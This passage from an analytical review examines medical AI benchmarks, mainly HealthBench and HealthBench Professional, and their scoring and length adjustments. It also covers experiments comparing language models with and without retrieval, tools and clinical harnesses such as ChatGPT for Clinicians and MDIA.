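HealthBench allows a better comparison, because OpenAI has run the same conversations on its models since GPT-4o. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* says OpenAI built it with 262 doctors from 60 countries. They produced 5,000 conversations in 49 languages, each ending where the model must reply. For each conversation, doctors wrote a rubric, a list of criteria describing what a good answer should do or what a bad one might do. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, which cover accuracy, completeness, communication, awareness of context and whether the model followed instructions.

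Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. A language model, GPT-4.1, acts as the grader and decides for each criterion whether the answer meets it. The score for one conversation is:

score = points for all criteria met, including negative ones ÷ total of the positive points available

The benchmark score is the average over all conversations, with a floor of zero.

In an invented example, a woman writes that her father, who takes a blood thinner, hit his head an hour ago and now has a mild headache. She asks whether he can sleep it off, and two models reply.

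| Criterion | Points | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to take him for emergency assessment now | +10 | met | met |
| Explains that the drug raises the risk of bleeding in the brain | +5 | met | met |
| Lists signs that mean she should call an ambulance | +4 | | met |
| Asks which drug he takes and when he last took it | +3 | | met |
| Suggests aspirin for the headache | −6 | | met |
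| Total, out of 22 | | 15 (68%) | 16 (73%) |

With these weights, the long answer scores higher because its two helpful additions outweigh its suggestion to take aspirin, which could make a bleed worse. A doctor could prevent this by giving the aspirin criterion −10, so the result depends on how carefully doctors set the penalties in each rubric.

OpenAI compared its grader, GPT-4.1, with doctors and found that it agreed with them about as often as they agreed with one another. This supports using it for averages over thousands of answers. But doctors often differ over whether an answer meets a criterion, so the grader often disagrees with them too. Rao and colleagues object more broadly that benchmarks of this kind use language models to generate cases and rubrics, although doctors wrote the criteria in HealthBench.

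Long answers have another advantage, because they have more chances to satisfy a positive criterion. OpenAI now corrects for this, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gives the rule. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score. Each additional 500 characters costs 2.99 points on HealthBench, and shorter answers gain at the same rate:

adjusted score = raw score − 2.99 × (length − 2,000) ÷ 500

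If the short answer above has 900 characters and the long one 3,000, their scores become 75 and 67, and the order reverses. OpenAI estimated the penalty by running several of its models at different levels of wordiness. The penalty corrects for the average effect of length, so it is the same for padding as for an equally long warning that the patient needed.

### One test, many models

OpenAI published the first long series with GPT-5 in 2025, before it introduced the length adjustment. HealthBench Hard contains 1,000 especially difficult conversations, and HealthBench Consensus uses only criteria that at least two physicians validated.

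| Model | HealthBench | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0 | 0.0 | 88.7 |
| o1 | 41.8 | 7.9 | 91.5 |
| o3 | 59.8 | 31.6 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5 thinking | 67.2 | 46.2 | 95.7 |

The main score doubled within about a year of model releases. Errors also fell, which matters more than the average score to a patient who gets a bad answer. In a separate chart, OpenAI reported errors in 20.6% of urgent situations for GPT-4o and 0.4% for GPT-5 thinking. If a study had tested GPT-4o in 2024 and drawn conclusions about AI in general, those conclusions would have been badly out of date by the end of 2025, at least for conversations like these.

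The later history looks quite different. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (June 2026) gave scores for six generations. A system card is a developer's published report on a new model's abilities and risks. The last column shows scores on HealthBench Professional, a newer test for clinicians.

| Model | HealthBench, raw | Mean length (characters) | HealthBench, adjusted | Professional, adjusted |
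|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.1 | 2,904 | 57.7 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.2 | 4,222 | 50.9 | 39.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.7 | 2,645 | 56.8 | 45.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.7 | 2,275 | 54.0 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 1,764 | 57.0 | 60.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's 57.0 is on a different scale from the 67.2 in the earlier table, so the lower number doesn't show that OpenAI's models have become worse at medicine. OpenAI has changed its implementation of the test as well as adding the length adjustment, and even GPT-5's raw score is now 63.1. Length makes a large difference for GPT-5.1, which has the highest raw HealthBench score in the table and the lowest adjusted one.

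On the adjusted scale, HealthBench scores did not improve over nearly a year of new models. OpenAI attributes this to the test being near its "noise ceiling", the point at which most of the remaining lost points come from disputable criteria and grading errors. That is plausible for a test whose graders agree only as well as doctors do, but a score of 57 leaves a lot of room for improvement, and the card gives no estimate of the ceiling. Scores on HealthBench Hard also stayed flat, at 34.7 for GPT-5 and 33.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The problem may be worse there, because selecting conversations on which models fail also picks up ones with faulty rubrics. The models may instead have stopped improving at this kind of answer, and the published scores alone do not rule that out.

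### HealthBench Professional

The newer test, HealthBench Professional, does show progress. *InclusionMed* (2026), an index that includes several public benchmarks, describes it as 525 cases in which the model writes the next reply in a conversation with a clinician. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for every case. The length penalty is milder, at 1.47 points per 500 characters.

OpenAI deliberately made HealthBench Professional difficult. About a third of the examples come from physicians who were trying to expose the models' weaknesses, and the hardest conversations are overrepresented by a factor of 3.5, according to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership). For example, if 10% of clinicians' conversations were hard, and a model scored 30 on those and 80 on the rest, it would average 75 in practice but 62.5 on a test where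 35% of the conversations were hard. A score of 60 on the benchmark therefore doesn't mean that a model handles 60% of clinicians' questions well, and the real figure could be considerably higher.

Physicians who wrote their own replies, with unlimited time and internet access, scored 43.7. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8. The physicians were at some disadvantage because doctors don't normally write long chat replies, and a rubric that rewards completeness suits a model better.

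GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5, which is 8.7 points above GPT-5.5 and the largest increase since GPT-5. Its answers were also shorter, but its raw score still rose from 57.2 to 64.1, so the gain did not come from the length adjustment alone. The two cheaper models in the family, Terra and Luna, scored 57.7 and 55.7. Both beat GPT-5.5, OpenAI's leading model two months earlier, so a study in the summer of 2026 could have chosen a cheap model and still used one that scored higher than OpenAI's best that spring.

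Scores for later models are less settled. The software company Vellum listed 63.4 for GPT-6 Astra when the model launched in September 2026, beside 60.9 for Claude Fable 5 and 56.6 for Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI changed Astra's HealthBench values on 22 September to correct a misconfiguration, according to the change log in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The launch score therefore cannot support a claim that Astra improved on Sol by three points. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower than the older Claude Fable 5, which shows that a later release does not always do better on a given test.

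The health section of the GPT-5.6 card does not state whether the models had search or any other tool. They probably had none, because the card gives GPT-5.4 a score of 48.1, the same figure that Becker's Physician Leadership gives for the base model. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's product for doctors. Vellum's comparison labels another benchmark "with tools" but does not label HealthBench Professional that way for either company's models.

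In the GPT-5.5 Instant card, OpenAI reports that it tried various prompts and scaffolds when testing for dangerous abilities in biology and cybersecurity, and it warns that those results are still a lower bound. It describes no comparable effort in the health section. This makes sense if the health scores are meant to compare one model with the next under constant conditions, but it makes the scores a poor guide to the most that a well-equipped system can do.

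### Exam questions and the Medmarks suite

Scores on exam-style tests such as MedQA reached their limit earlier, and some of the errors that leading models still make may be due to faults in the questions. Models can also do well on exams but show weaker judgement. In *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning*, a study of prenatal diagnosis, ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no errors on matching questions, but on case-based questions in the same exam even the best model scored up to 25 percentage points lower than a chief physician.

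One response to saturation is to run many tests together. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) tested 61 models on 30 public benchmarks, with all the code open. Nineteen of the benchmarks use questions that a program can grade, such as multiple-choice questions and calculations. Language models grade the open-ended ones. Most of the tasks use no tools, although two simulate a patient encounter over several turns.

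The suite's results show that whether a test is saturated depends on which models take it. The models averaged 78.4% on MedQA because many were small, and MedQA still separates small models from the leaders. The hardest checkable test was MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions, with an average of about 24%. Large open models scored about 29% on it and tiny ones about 15%. These averages are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026, since the newest GPT model in the suite was GPT-5.2.

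Medmarks also shows that a model's rank depends on the type of question. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first on the checkable tests and eighth of twelve on the open-ended ones. GPT-5.2 was slightly behind GPT-5.1 on the checkable tests and slightly ahead on the open-ended ones, so the upgrade made little difference overall. Warner and colleagues rank models by win rate, which measures how often a model beats the others in the pool. Win rates help in choosing among the models available at one time, but they cannot track progress over the years, because adding weak models to the pool raises the other models' win rates.

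Some apparent errors were faults in the marking. In early runs, models lost points for correct answers written in an unexpected form, and even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when the prompt asked for a short answer. Warner and colleagues rewrote the marking program to accept such answers. Many models also changed their answers when the options appeared in a different order, particularly the smaller ones and Grok 4. Anyone who compares an old model with a new one using different marking programs could mistake either effect for a change in medical ability. The same caution applies to HealthBench in this suite, because Warner and colleagues replaced the GPT-4.1 grader with the cheaper GPT-5 mini.

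### Why a score can rise

A model may score higher because it has become better at medicine, because its training data included the test, or because its developer trained it to give answers that score well on the rubric.

Tests with new or altered questions can help detect memorization. *LiveMedBench* (2026) keeps adding cases from online medical discussions, and 38 models did consistently worse on cases that appeared after their training data ended. Memorization would produce that pattern, but so would new drugs and guidelines that the models had no chance to learn. Rewording old questions avoids this problem because the medicine stays the same. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) did this and found that the score of PLLuM-70B, a Polish model, fell much more than that of the general model Llama-3.3-70B. This suggests that some models rely on familiar wording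 far more than others, so it would be wrong to discount every model's score by the same amount for contamination.

HealthBench's conversations and rubrics have been public since 2025, so later models may well have trained on copies of them. If they did, the training has not obviously helped, because the adjusted scores have barely changed since GPT-5.

Training toward the rubric is harder to rule out, and it can happen without cheating. For example, a developer's doctors might reward answers that ask for missing details and explain when to seek urgent care. If the developer trains its next model to do both, and the model does so in nearly every reply, its score will rise on any rubric that rewards the same habits. This helps patients who need those questions and that advice, but others just get a longer list of warnings.

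OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a network of more than 260 physicians who have reviewed over 700,000 model responses. Their feedback is turned into rubrics and informs how ChatGPT answers. The description closely matches the group that built HealthBench, including the 60 countries and 49 languages. OpenAI does not say that it trains on HealthBench, but the same view of a good answer apparently shapes both ChatGPT and the benchmark.

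OpenAI offers some evidence from outside the benchmark that the gains are real. A separate panel of physicians preferred answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI's free model, to answers that other physicians had written with unlimited time. The share of real health responses flagged for a factual problem fell by 71% in two months. Both results give the claim some support, but OpenAI ran both checks, and the panel judged many of the same qualities that earn points under the rubrics.

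The announcement is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's published scores. It describes GPT-5.5 Instant, the free model, as similar to the company's frontier models on a combination of health tests that includes HealthBench Professional. On that test, GPT-5.5 Instant scored 38.4 in the May system card, while the full GPT-5.5 scored 51.8 in the June card. OpenAI may have updated the free model in between, or the other tests in the combination may have made up the difference. The free model that people used in May also scored lower on HealthBench Professional than GPT-5 from the previous summer.

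OpenAI reports that improvements on HealthBench Professional have predicted improvements on other evaluations that it held out from development. This is the right kind of evidence against training toward the rubric, because a model that had learned only to score well on one test's rubric should not improve on the others. OpenAI has not published those evaluations in the card, so outside researchers cannot check how different they are from HealthBench Professional.

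## Experiments with retrieval, search and medical calculators

Almost all the scores in the previous section come from models that answered from memory. Most medical experiments that compare the same model with and without a tool have tested retrieval, which supplies text from a collection of documents. A few have offered models databases and calculation programs. The results range from a loss of several points to a gain of 87 points, depending mostly on the kind of question.

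### How retrieval works

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means finding passages relevant to a question and placing them in the model's input before it answers. Developers first choose documents, such as textbooks or treatment guidelines, split them into short passages and build a searchable index.

Sultana, Moosa and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering*, built a retrieval pipeline for MedQA, the licensing-exam benchmark. The model first turns the exam question into a shorter search query, because most of the question's words describe the patient and would not appear in a textbook. For example, it turned a long question about a seven-year-old with asthma, whose chest tightens when he plays in his mother's garden, into "allergic asthma pollen exposure Th2 IL-4 IgE class switching mediator". The question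 asks which mediator, or signalling molecule, an experiment describes, and the query already includes a guess, IL-4. If the guess is wrong, the search will tend to find passages about the wrong molecule, so the pipeline also searches with the original question to reduce this risk.

Next comes the search. A keyword search scores each passage by the words it shares with the query, and rare words count for more. A dense search converts the query and every passage into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and picks the passages whose lists are closest to the query's. It can therefore match "heart attack" to a passage that only uses "myocardial infarction". Some systems run both searches and merge the rankings. Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, used this formula:

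score = 1 ÷ (60 + rank in keyword search) + 1 ÷ (60 + rank in dense search)

A passage that ranks tenth in both searches scores 0.0286, while one that ranks first in one search and fortieth in the other scores 0.0264. The formula therefore gives higher scores to passages on which the two methods agree.

A slower model then reranks the candidates by scoring each one together with the query. In the MedQA pipeline, this step reduces as many as 150 candidates to six. The harness inserts the six passages into the prompt, up to 1,200 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and the language model answers the question.

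All of this happens once, before the model starts answering. If the six passages are about the wrong disease, the model has no useful evidence and may be misled. An agent with a search tool can instead read the results, search again in different words, open the full document containing a promising passage, and stop when it has enough. This takes more time and computation, and it works only if the agent detects that information is missing.

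### Why exam scores barely move

Retrieval can change many answers without changing the score. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) tested Gemma 3, a general model, and MedGemma, a version of it with further training on medical text. Both are small, with four billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with about a trillion in some open-weight models. Each model answered all 1,273 MedQA test questions both without retrieved passages and with up to three per question.

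| Model | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 46.4% | 47.3% |
| MedGemma 4B | 53.3% | 51.4% |

Medical training added 6.8 points, while neither change from retrieval was statistically significant. The passages still influenced the models' answers. With retrieval, Gemma 3 got 156 questions right that it had got wrong without it, and 145 wrong that it had got right. MedGemma gained 124 correct answers and lost 148.

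Buskila suggests four possible reasons. Exam questions may need reasoning more than facts. The passages, which came from answer explanations in another exam collection, may not have been authoritative enough. A model this small may struggle to both read three passages and solve the question. MedGemma may already have learned most of the material. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because nobody judged whether the passages were relevant.

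Eighteen medical experts judged retrieved passages for *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025). They made 80,502 judgements on 200 questions, half from real patients and half in the style of the US licensing exam. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B answered every question with and without 16 retrieved passages.

The search performed badly. Only 22% of the passages it found were relevant, and for 31% of the questions it found no relevant passages. The passages supported only 33% of the statements on the experts' list of what a complete answer must include. GPT-4o then used the search results poorly. It cited an average of 1.8 relevant passages and 2.6 irrelevant ones per answer, and it overlooked about half of the relevant passages available.

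With retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's answers that contained no factual error fell by six points from 68%, which is 12 of the 200 answers. Counted by individual statement, accuracy fell by only 1.6 points. The experts agreed only moderately on what was factually correct, so the smaller difference deserves little weight. Completeness fell slightly too, but not for every kind of statement:

| Required statements | GPT-4o without retrieval | GPT-4o with retrieval |
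|---|---|---|
| A passage supported the statement and GPT-4o cited it | 68.2% included | 71.7% included |
| A passage supported the statement but GPT-4o did not cite it | 65.3% | 60.6% |
| No passage supported the statement | 64.2% | 62.1% |

Retrieval helped only when the search found the evidence and the model used it. The grouping itself creates part of this contrast, because a model that includes a statement is more likely to cite the passage that supports it. The middle column is more informative. GPT-4o included about two-thirds of the required statements from memory, while the retrieved passages supported about one-third. For most questions, the search found less of the required information than the model could supply from memory.

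Kim and colleagues then tried to fix the pipeline by training a filter on the experts' judgements to remove irrelevant passages and using the model's first answer as a new search query. With both changes, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 67.2% to 76.2% on MedQA and from 52.8% to 64.8% on MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions. GPT-4o, which scored 92.2% on MedQA without retrieval, did not improve on that test, but it gained 3.4 points on MedMCQA and 6.6 on the expert-level MedXpertQA. These are the best results from six settings for the number of passages inserted, so a team that fixed the number in advance should expect somewhat less. Still, they show that poor search caused part of the original failure, and that better search helps mainly where the model has a lot of room to improve.

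### Irrelevant passages and unused evidence

Nourbakhsh and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons. They tested five open-weight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on ten question sets, using four search methods and four collections to search: PubMed abstracts, medical textbooks, Yahoo Answers and an archive of online consultations with doctors.

On open-ended questions, the largest average gain for any model was 1.2 points, from 13.1 to 14.2 out of 100 on ROUGE-L. This metric measures how much wording an answer shares with a reference answer, so a correct answer in different words scores badly. The clearest gain was on BioASQ, whose questions experts base on the biomedical literature. Llama-3.1-8B's score on it rose from 21.7 to 27.4 when the model could search PubMed abstracts.

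On multiple-choice questions, retrieval often lowered accuracy. Mistral-7B fell from 75.7% to between 68.6% and 72.3%, depending on the collection. These changes may not all be due to the medical content of the passages. On MedQA, Llama-3.1-70B scored 91.7% with passages from Yahoo Answers and 81.1% with passages from medical textbooks. Better medical content is unlikely to explain a ten-point advantage for Yahoo Answers, and the layout or length of the passages may have affected how the model gave its answer. In a separate test, Llama-3.1-8B scored 10% when its prompt contained ten worked examples. Random guessing would give about 25%, so the model had probably stopped producing usable answers. Some of the losses from retrieval in small models may have the same cause.

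To distinguish search failures from failures to use the evidence found, Nourbakhsh and colleagues selected 100 research questions for which a language model judged that every search method had found enough information to give an answer. They then added 20 unrelated documents to the same results.

| Model | No retrieval | Relevant passages (keyword search) | The same with 20 unrelated documents |
|---|---|---|---|
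| Llama-3.1-8B | 41% | 58% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 41% | 66% | 26% |
| Mistral-7B | 46% | 51% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41% | 38% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38% | 35% | 25% |

The authors conclude that the models are held back mainly by their weak use of evidence, not by the quality of the search. The results for the two Qwen models support this, since neither gained anything from passages containing the answer. But the quality of the passages mattered a great deal for Llama-3.1-70B, which gained 25 points from relevant passages and lost 40 when irrelevant ones were added. Each figure comes from only 100 questions and could be off by about ten points either way, but the losses in the last column are too large and consistent to be chance.

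None of the five was a frontier model, and the experiments did not include reranking or repeated search. The authors acknowledge that stronger models might use the evidence better.

### What a better pipeline adds

Sultana and colleagues report a clearer gain on MedQA. Their main model, an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama trained on medical text, scored 55.5% without retrieval and 60.5% with the full pipeline, a statistically significant difference. Reranking raised scores by an average of 1.4 points and rewriting the query by 0.9, while combining keyword and dense search lowered them by 1.9 points compared with dense search alone. The best result is the highest of 40 configurations tried on the same questions, so it is probably a little too high.

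The gain nearly disappeared when the model reasoned step by step before choosing an answer. It then scored 59.7% without retrieval and 60.3% with it, which was not a significant difference. A simpler pipeline, without rewriting or reranking, lowered the score to 57.1%. Reasoning and retrieval apparently corrected many of the same mistakes, so a model that does one has less to gain from the other. The whole test took 14 minutes with the best retrieval pipeline and 53 with reasoning alone.

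The documents were MedQA's own textbooks, which contain the evidence for most of the questions, yet the model still got two in five wrong. Either the search missed the relevant pages or the model could not apply them to the patient described. The accuracy figures alone do not show which was more common.

An agent that can search repeatedly might do better. *Agentic memory-augmented retrieval and evidence grounding for medical question-answering tasks* describes a system that calls its own search and reranking tools. The system scored 83.0% on questions from Step 1 of the US licensing exam and 86.2% on Step 2, compared with 80.7% and 81.7% for GPT-4. On Step 3, GPT-4 scored higher, with 89.8% to the system's 88.5%. This is weak evidence for repeated search, because the comparison is between a complete system and an old model by itself, so we can't tell which part of the system made the difference.

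### Questions about a hospital's own documents

Retrieval matters far more when the answer depends on documents the model may never have seen. Enda, Saito and colleagues tested this at Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan in *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026). Their 7,954 files included hospital manuals, billing rules and treatment guidelines. The team wrote 180 questions about the files, and the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 answered each one three times in each of three setups.

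In the first setup, the model had no documents. In the second, it received the ten best passages from a single keyword search that used the question as its query. In the third, it could list, search and read the documents itself and run code on them. The table gives the results after the authors corrected 18 errors made by the automatic grader.

| Type of question | Number | No documents | One fixed search | Interactive access |
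|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up one fact | 73 | 0% | 95.4% | 100% |
| Combine several sources | 39 | 0% | 92.3% | 98.3% |
| Filter or count | 30 | 0% | 13.3% | 87.8% |
| Answer is not in the documents | 18 | 100% | 96.3% | 98.1% |
| Read a figure or table | 11 | 0% | 81.8% | 100% |
| Identify the right edition | 9 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| All | 180 | 10.0% | 80.6% | 97.4% |

The design of the test made most of the rise from 10.0% to 97.4% inevitable. Without documents, the model replied that the information was unavailable, which is correct for the 18 of 180 questions (10%) whose answers are not in the collection and wrong for the other 162. The 10% therefore depends on how many unanswerable questions the team included, and does not measure the model's medical knowledge. Kimi K2.6 scored 480 out of 500 on the 2026 Japanese licensing exam. It may also have known some of the guidelines and billing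 rules, which are public, but it got no credit for knowledge it did not use.

The comparison between one fixed search and interactive access is more informative. About three-quarters of the gap between their scores comes from the 30 filtering and counting questions. Without them, the scores would be 94% with the fixed search and 99% with interactive access. An example might be a request for every billing category with a standard stay above a certain length. Ten passages that resemble the question are unlikely to include every matching category, and those passages don't show how many are missing. Even when the fixed search had found part of every document needed, only 12 of 32 answers were correct. An agent can write a short program to search all the files and count the matches. With code alone, the model got 91.1% of the filtering and counting questions right, compared with 74.4% with the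 document tools but no code.

Interactive access took an average of 26 seconds and seven tool calls per question. On questions that required looking up one fact, it scored less than five points higher than a single search, so a hospital could reasonably use a single search for those and keep interactive access for questions about many documents.

The fixed search was also a fairly weak baseline, with no dense search, rewriting or reranking, while the interactive agent received an introduction to the collection and seven guides to searching it. The team that wrote the questions had also built the collection. A better fixed pipeline would probably narrow the gap on lookup questions, but a few inserted passages are a poor basis for counting, however well the search ranks them.

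### Tools that models leave unused

The model in the hospital test could hardly avoid using the documents, but models in other experiments had useful tools and mostly did not use them.

Gao, Noori and colleagues (2026), in *An AI agent for treatment reasoning over a biomedical tool universe*, gave models access to 212 tools that look up drug labels, interactions, side effects and similar information. They tested the models on 456 treatment cases. Each case compares drugs approved for the same disease, some of which are unsuitable because of something about the patient, such as pregnancy or another medicine. They also trained their own agent, ATHENA-R1, to use the tools. It runs on a model with eight billion parameters.

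| System | Access to tools | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | None | 72.2% |
| GPT-5 | Optional | 66.9% |
| GPT-5 | At least one call required per case | 70.2% |
| ATHENA-R1 | Optional, but used on every case | 82.9% |

When GPT-5 could choose whether to use the tools, it used them on 1% of the cases, or about five. Its score fell by 5.3 points, or about 24 cases, so bad results from the tools cannot explain most of the fall. The extra instructions may have distracted the model, or the two runs may have differed partly by chance. The 66.9% score measures how GPT-5 performs with tools available, but it is almost no evidence of how GPT-5 performs when it uses them.

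Forcing GPT-5 to make one tool call did not help either, though this is a limited test, since choosing between drugs may take several lookups. Gao and colleagues conclude that access to tools is not enough and that models have to learn how to gather evidence and reason about it. Their training results support this. Training raised the base model's score from 39.2% to 74.8% under the same marking method. Two other models of similar size, trained to use tools in general, scored only 13.4% and 5.9% with the same tools.

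The size of ATHENA-R1's lead is also uncertain. All the systems wrote free-text answers, which a copy of GPT-5 then matched to the answer options. When ATHENA-R1 matched its own answers instead, it scored 74.8%, only 2.6 points above GPT-5 without tools. The cases came from the same official drug labels that the tools search, which is a fair way to test whether an agent consults a label but favours a system trained to do so. It also tests a narrower skill than making treatment decisions in general.

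*MedMCP-Calc* shows the same reluctance in more detail, with counts of the tool calls for each of its 118 calculation tasks. The agents could query the patient database, search the web for formulas and run Python code, but they had no ready-made medical calculators.

| Model | Database queries per task | Python runs per task | Required values found | Calculations correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.19 | 3.93 | 71.1% | 33.9% |
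| GPT-5 | 3.85 | 0.06 | 53.1% | 26.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.42 | 3.41 | 19.3% | 1.0% |
| CalcMate-4B | 7.97 | 7.32 | 71.1% | 15.0% |

GPT-5 ran code about once in every 17 tasks. It queried the database regularly, because it had no patient data otherwise, but it did nearly all the arithmetic without code. Web searches were also rare. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged fewer than one search per ten tasks, so it mostly relied on formulas from memory. Models tended to use a tool only when they could not proceed without it, even if other tools would have made their work more reliable.

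Using tools more often does not guarantee a better result. Llama-3.1-70B ran code almost as often as Claude Opus 4.5 but got 1% of the calculations right, because even correct code gives a wrong answer if the formula or values are wrong. CalcMate-4B is a small model trained to look up each formula, query the database and compute with code. Training raised the share of required values it found from 9.3% to 71.1%, level with Claude Opus 4.5, but it still got less than half as many calculations right as Claude Opus 4.5 did.

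The test did not include a run without tools, so it cannot show how much the tools helped. GPT-5 failed to find almost half of the values it needed and chose only about 60% of the right calculators, which suggests that arithmetic was not its main obstacle.

### The pattern by type of question

The results are easier to reconcile when sorted by what each question requires. Each figure is the change relative to the same model without retrieval or tools.

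| What the question requires | Change in score | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Standard exam knowledge (MedQA) | No significant gain to +9 points for small models; none for GPT-4o | 4 to 8 billion parameters; GPT-4o |
| Expert-level exam knowledge (MedXpertQA) | +7 to +8 points with a repaired pipeline | Llama-3.1-8B; GPT-4o |
| Findings from research papers, with relevant passages supplied | −3 to +25 points | 7 to 72 billion parameters |
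| One fact from a hospital's documents | +95 points with one search, +100 with interactive access | Kimi K2.6 |
| A count across a hospital's documents | +13 points with one search, +88 with interactive access | Kimi K2.6 |
| A drug choice based on official labels | −5 points with optional tools, −2 with a compulsory call | GPT-5 |

Most of the evidence that retrieval fails comes from small models or from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Larger models may be better at ignoring bad passages. In the expert evaluation by Kim and colleagues, GPT-4o's statements that cited an irrelevant passage were still correct 95.2% of the time, compared with 85.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. I therefore expect retrieval to make little difference on ordinary exam questions, which current frontier models already answer almost perfectly from memory.

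The large gains on hospital documents come from a single study of one model, though that model dates from April 2026 and is the newest in the table. The figures for unused tools may go out of date sooner, because GPT-5 came out in 2025 and how often a model calls a tool depends on its training and instructions as well as its ability. Claude Opus 4.5, also released in 2025, ran code about 65 times as often as GPT-5 on the same calculation tasks.

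## The same model with and without a clinical harness

A clinical product combines search, calculators and other tools with instructions, checks and rules about what the model sees. Its overall effect may therefore be larger or smaller than would be expected from the effect of each part alone.

### GPT-5.4 and ChatGPT for Clinicians

In April 2026, OpenAI published HealthBench Professional scores for GPT-5.4 with and without a clinical harness. The model scored 48.1 by itself and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free workspace for verified health professionals in the US. Physicians with web access scored 43.7.

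The gain of 10.9 points is large for this test. Scores for the bare models had risen by only 1.9 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, over about seven months. But in June, the newer GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly higher without the workspace than GPT-5.4 had with it.

The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that the workspace adds cited search across millions of peer-reviewed sources, longer literature reviews, and stored templates for routine jobs such as referral letters. On 355 questions for which three doctors had each named the correct sources, the workspace cited those sources more often than human doctors did. This suggests that the search works, but does not show how much it contributed to the 10.9 points.

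Some of the gain may not come from the tools. Because of the length penalty, an instruction that shortened the average answer by 1,000 characters would add about three points if the content stayed the same. OpenAI designed both the product and the test, so the workspace's instructions may also steer the model towards the kind of answer the rubrics reward.

Outside researchers cannot check these possibilities. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, object that OpenAI published no confidence intervals, individual answers or grading transcripts. But OpenAI did release the test cases, so other developers can run their own systems on them.

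### What MDIA added to Gemini

Cruz and Rey-Blanco tested the same model with and without MDIA, a system built by their employer, TietAI. In MDIA, an intake agent first gathers evidence on each case with 14 tools, including PubMed, drug labels, a medical calculator, a web search and a check for dangerous combinations of drug and patient condition. A router reads the resulting file and passes it to a specialist in gastroenterology, ophthalmology or neurology, or to a generalist. Another agent turns the specialist's notes into a reply, and a verifier checks its safety and format. Cruz and Rey-Blanco call this a seven-node graph, although their table lists eight nodes, and each case passes through five of them.

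MDIA scored 62.7 on all 525 cases, 3.7 points above ChatGPT for Clinicians. Cruz and Rey-Blanco estimated the standard error of their score at about 2.3 points by repeatedly resampling the cases. If OpenAI's score has a similar error and the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is:

√(2.3² + 2.3²) ≈ 3.3 points

The 95% confidence interval for the lead then runs from about −3 to +10 points, so MDIA may not be better. By the same calculation, the 10.9-point gain from OpenAI's workspace is too large to be chance. A case-by-case comparison would be more precise but would require OpenAI's individual answers.

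The paper also highlights MDIA's 14.6-point lead over bare GPT-5.4. That lead reflects a different model as well as the harness, because MDIA runs on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A better baseline is bare Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 43.8 in OpenAI's tests, 18.9 points below MDIA.

Part of this gain probably comes from fitting the system to the test. TietAI ran successive versions on the same 525 cases and chose the three specialties based on where earlier versions had lost points. The developers also wrote specific medical facts into the system's instructions. Two of these facts, a 2017 change to advice on antibiotics before dental work and a risk of jaw damage after cancer treatment, also appear in the paper's list of rubric items that MDIA had missed. The system will therefore probably do better on these 525 cases than on new ones, and the paper reports no separate set of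 unseen cases.

The successive versions still show how much a score can depend on software details. Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded each version's answers.

| Version | Main change | Graded by GPT-5.4 | Graded by Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0.36 | Receives only the user's last message | 52.2 | 61.0 |
| 1.0.39 | Reasoning model changed from Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro | 50.6 | 59.4 |
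| 1.0.40 | Receives the whole conversation | 58.5 | 66.0 |
| 1.0.41 | Unreliable websites removed from search results | 57.8 | 67.4 |
| 1.0.50 | All the agents run, with better search instructions | 61.7 | 67.7 |
| 1.0.53 | Shorter answers | 62.7 | 65.9 |

#### The missing half of the conversation

The largest single gain came from correcting a fault in TietAI's testing software. In 115 of the 525 cases, the user writes more than once. For example, a user might ask about the FODMAP diet, which restricts certain carbohydrates, and then request a table of permitted foods. Up to version 1.0.39, the software passed only the last message to MDIA, which had to write the table without knowing which diet the user meant.

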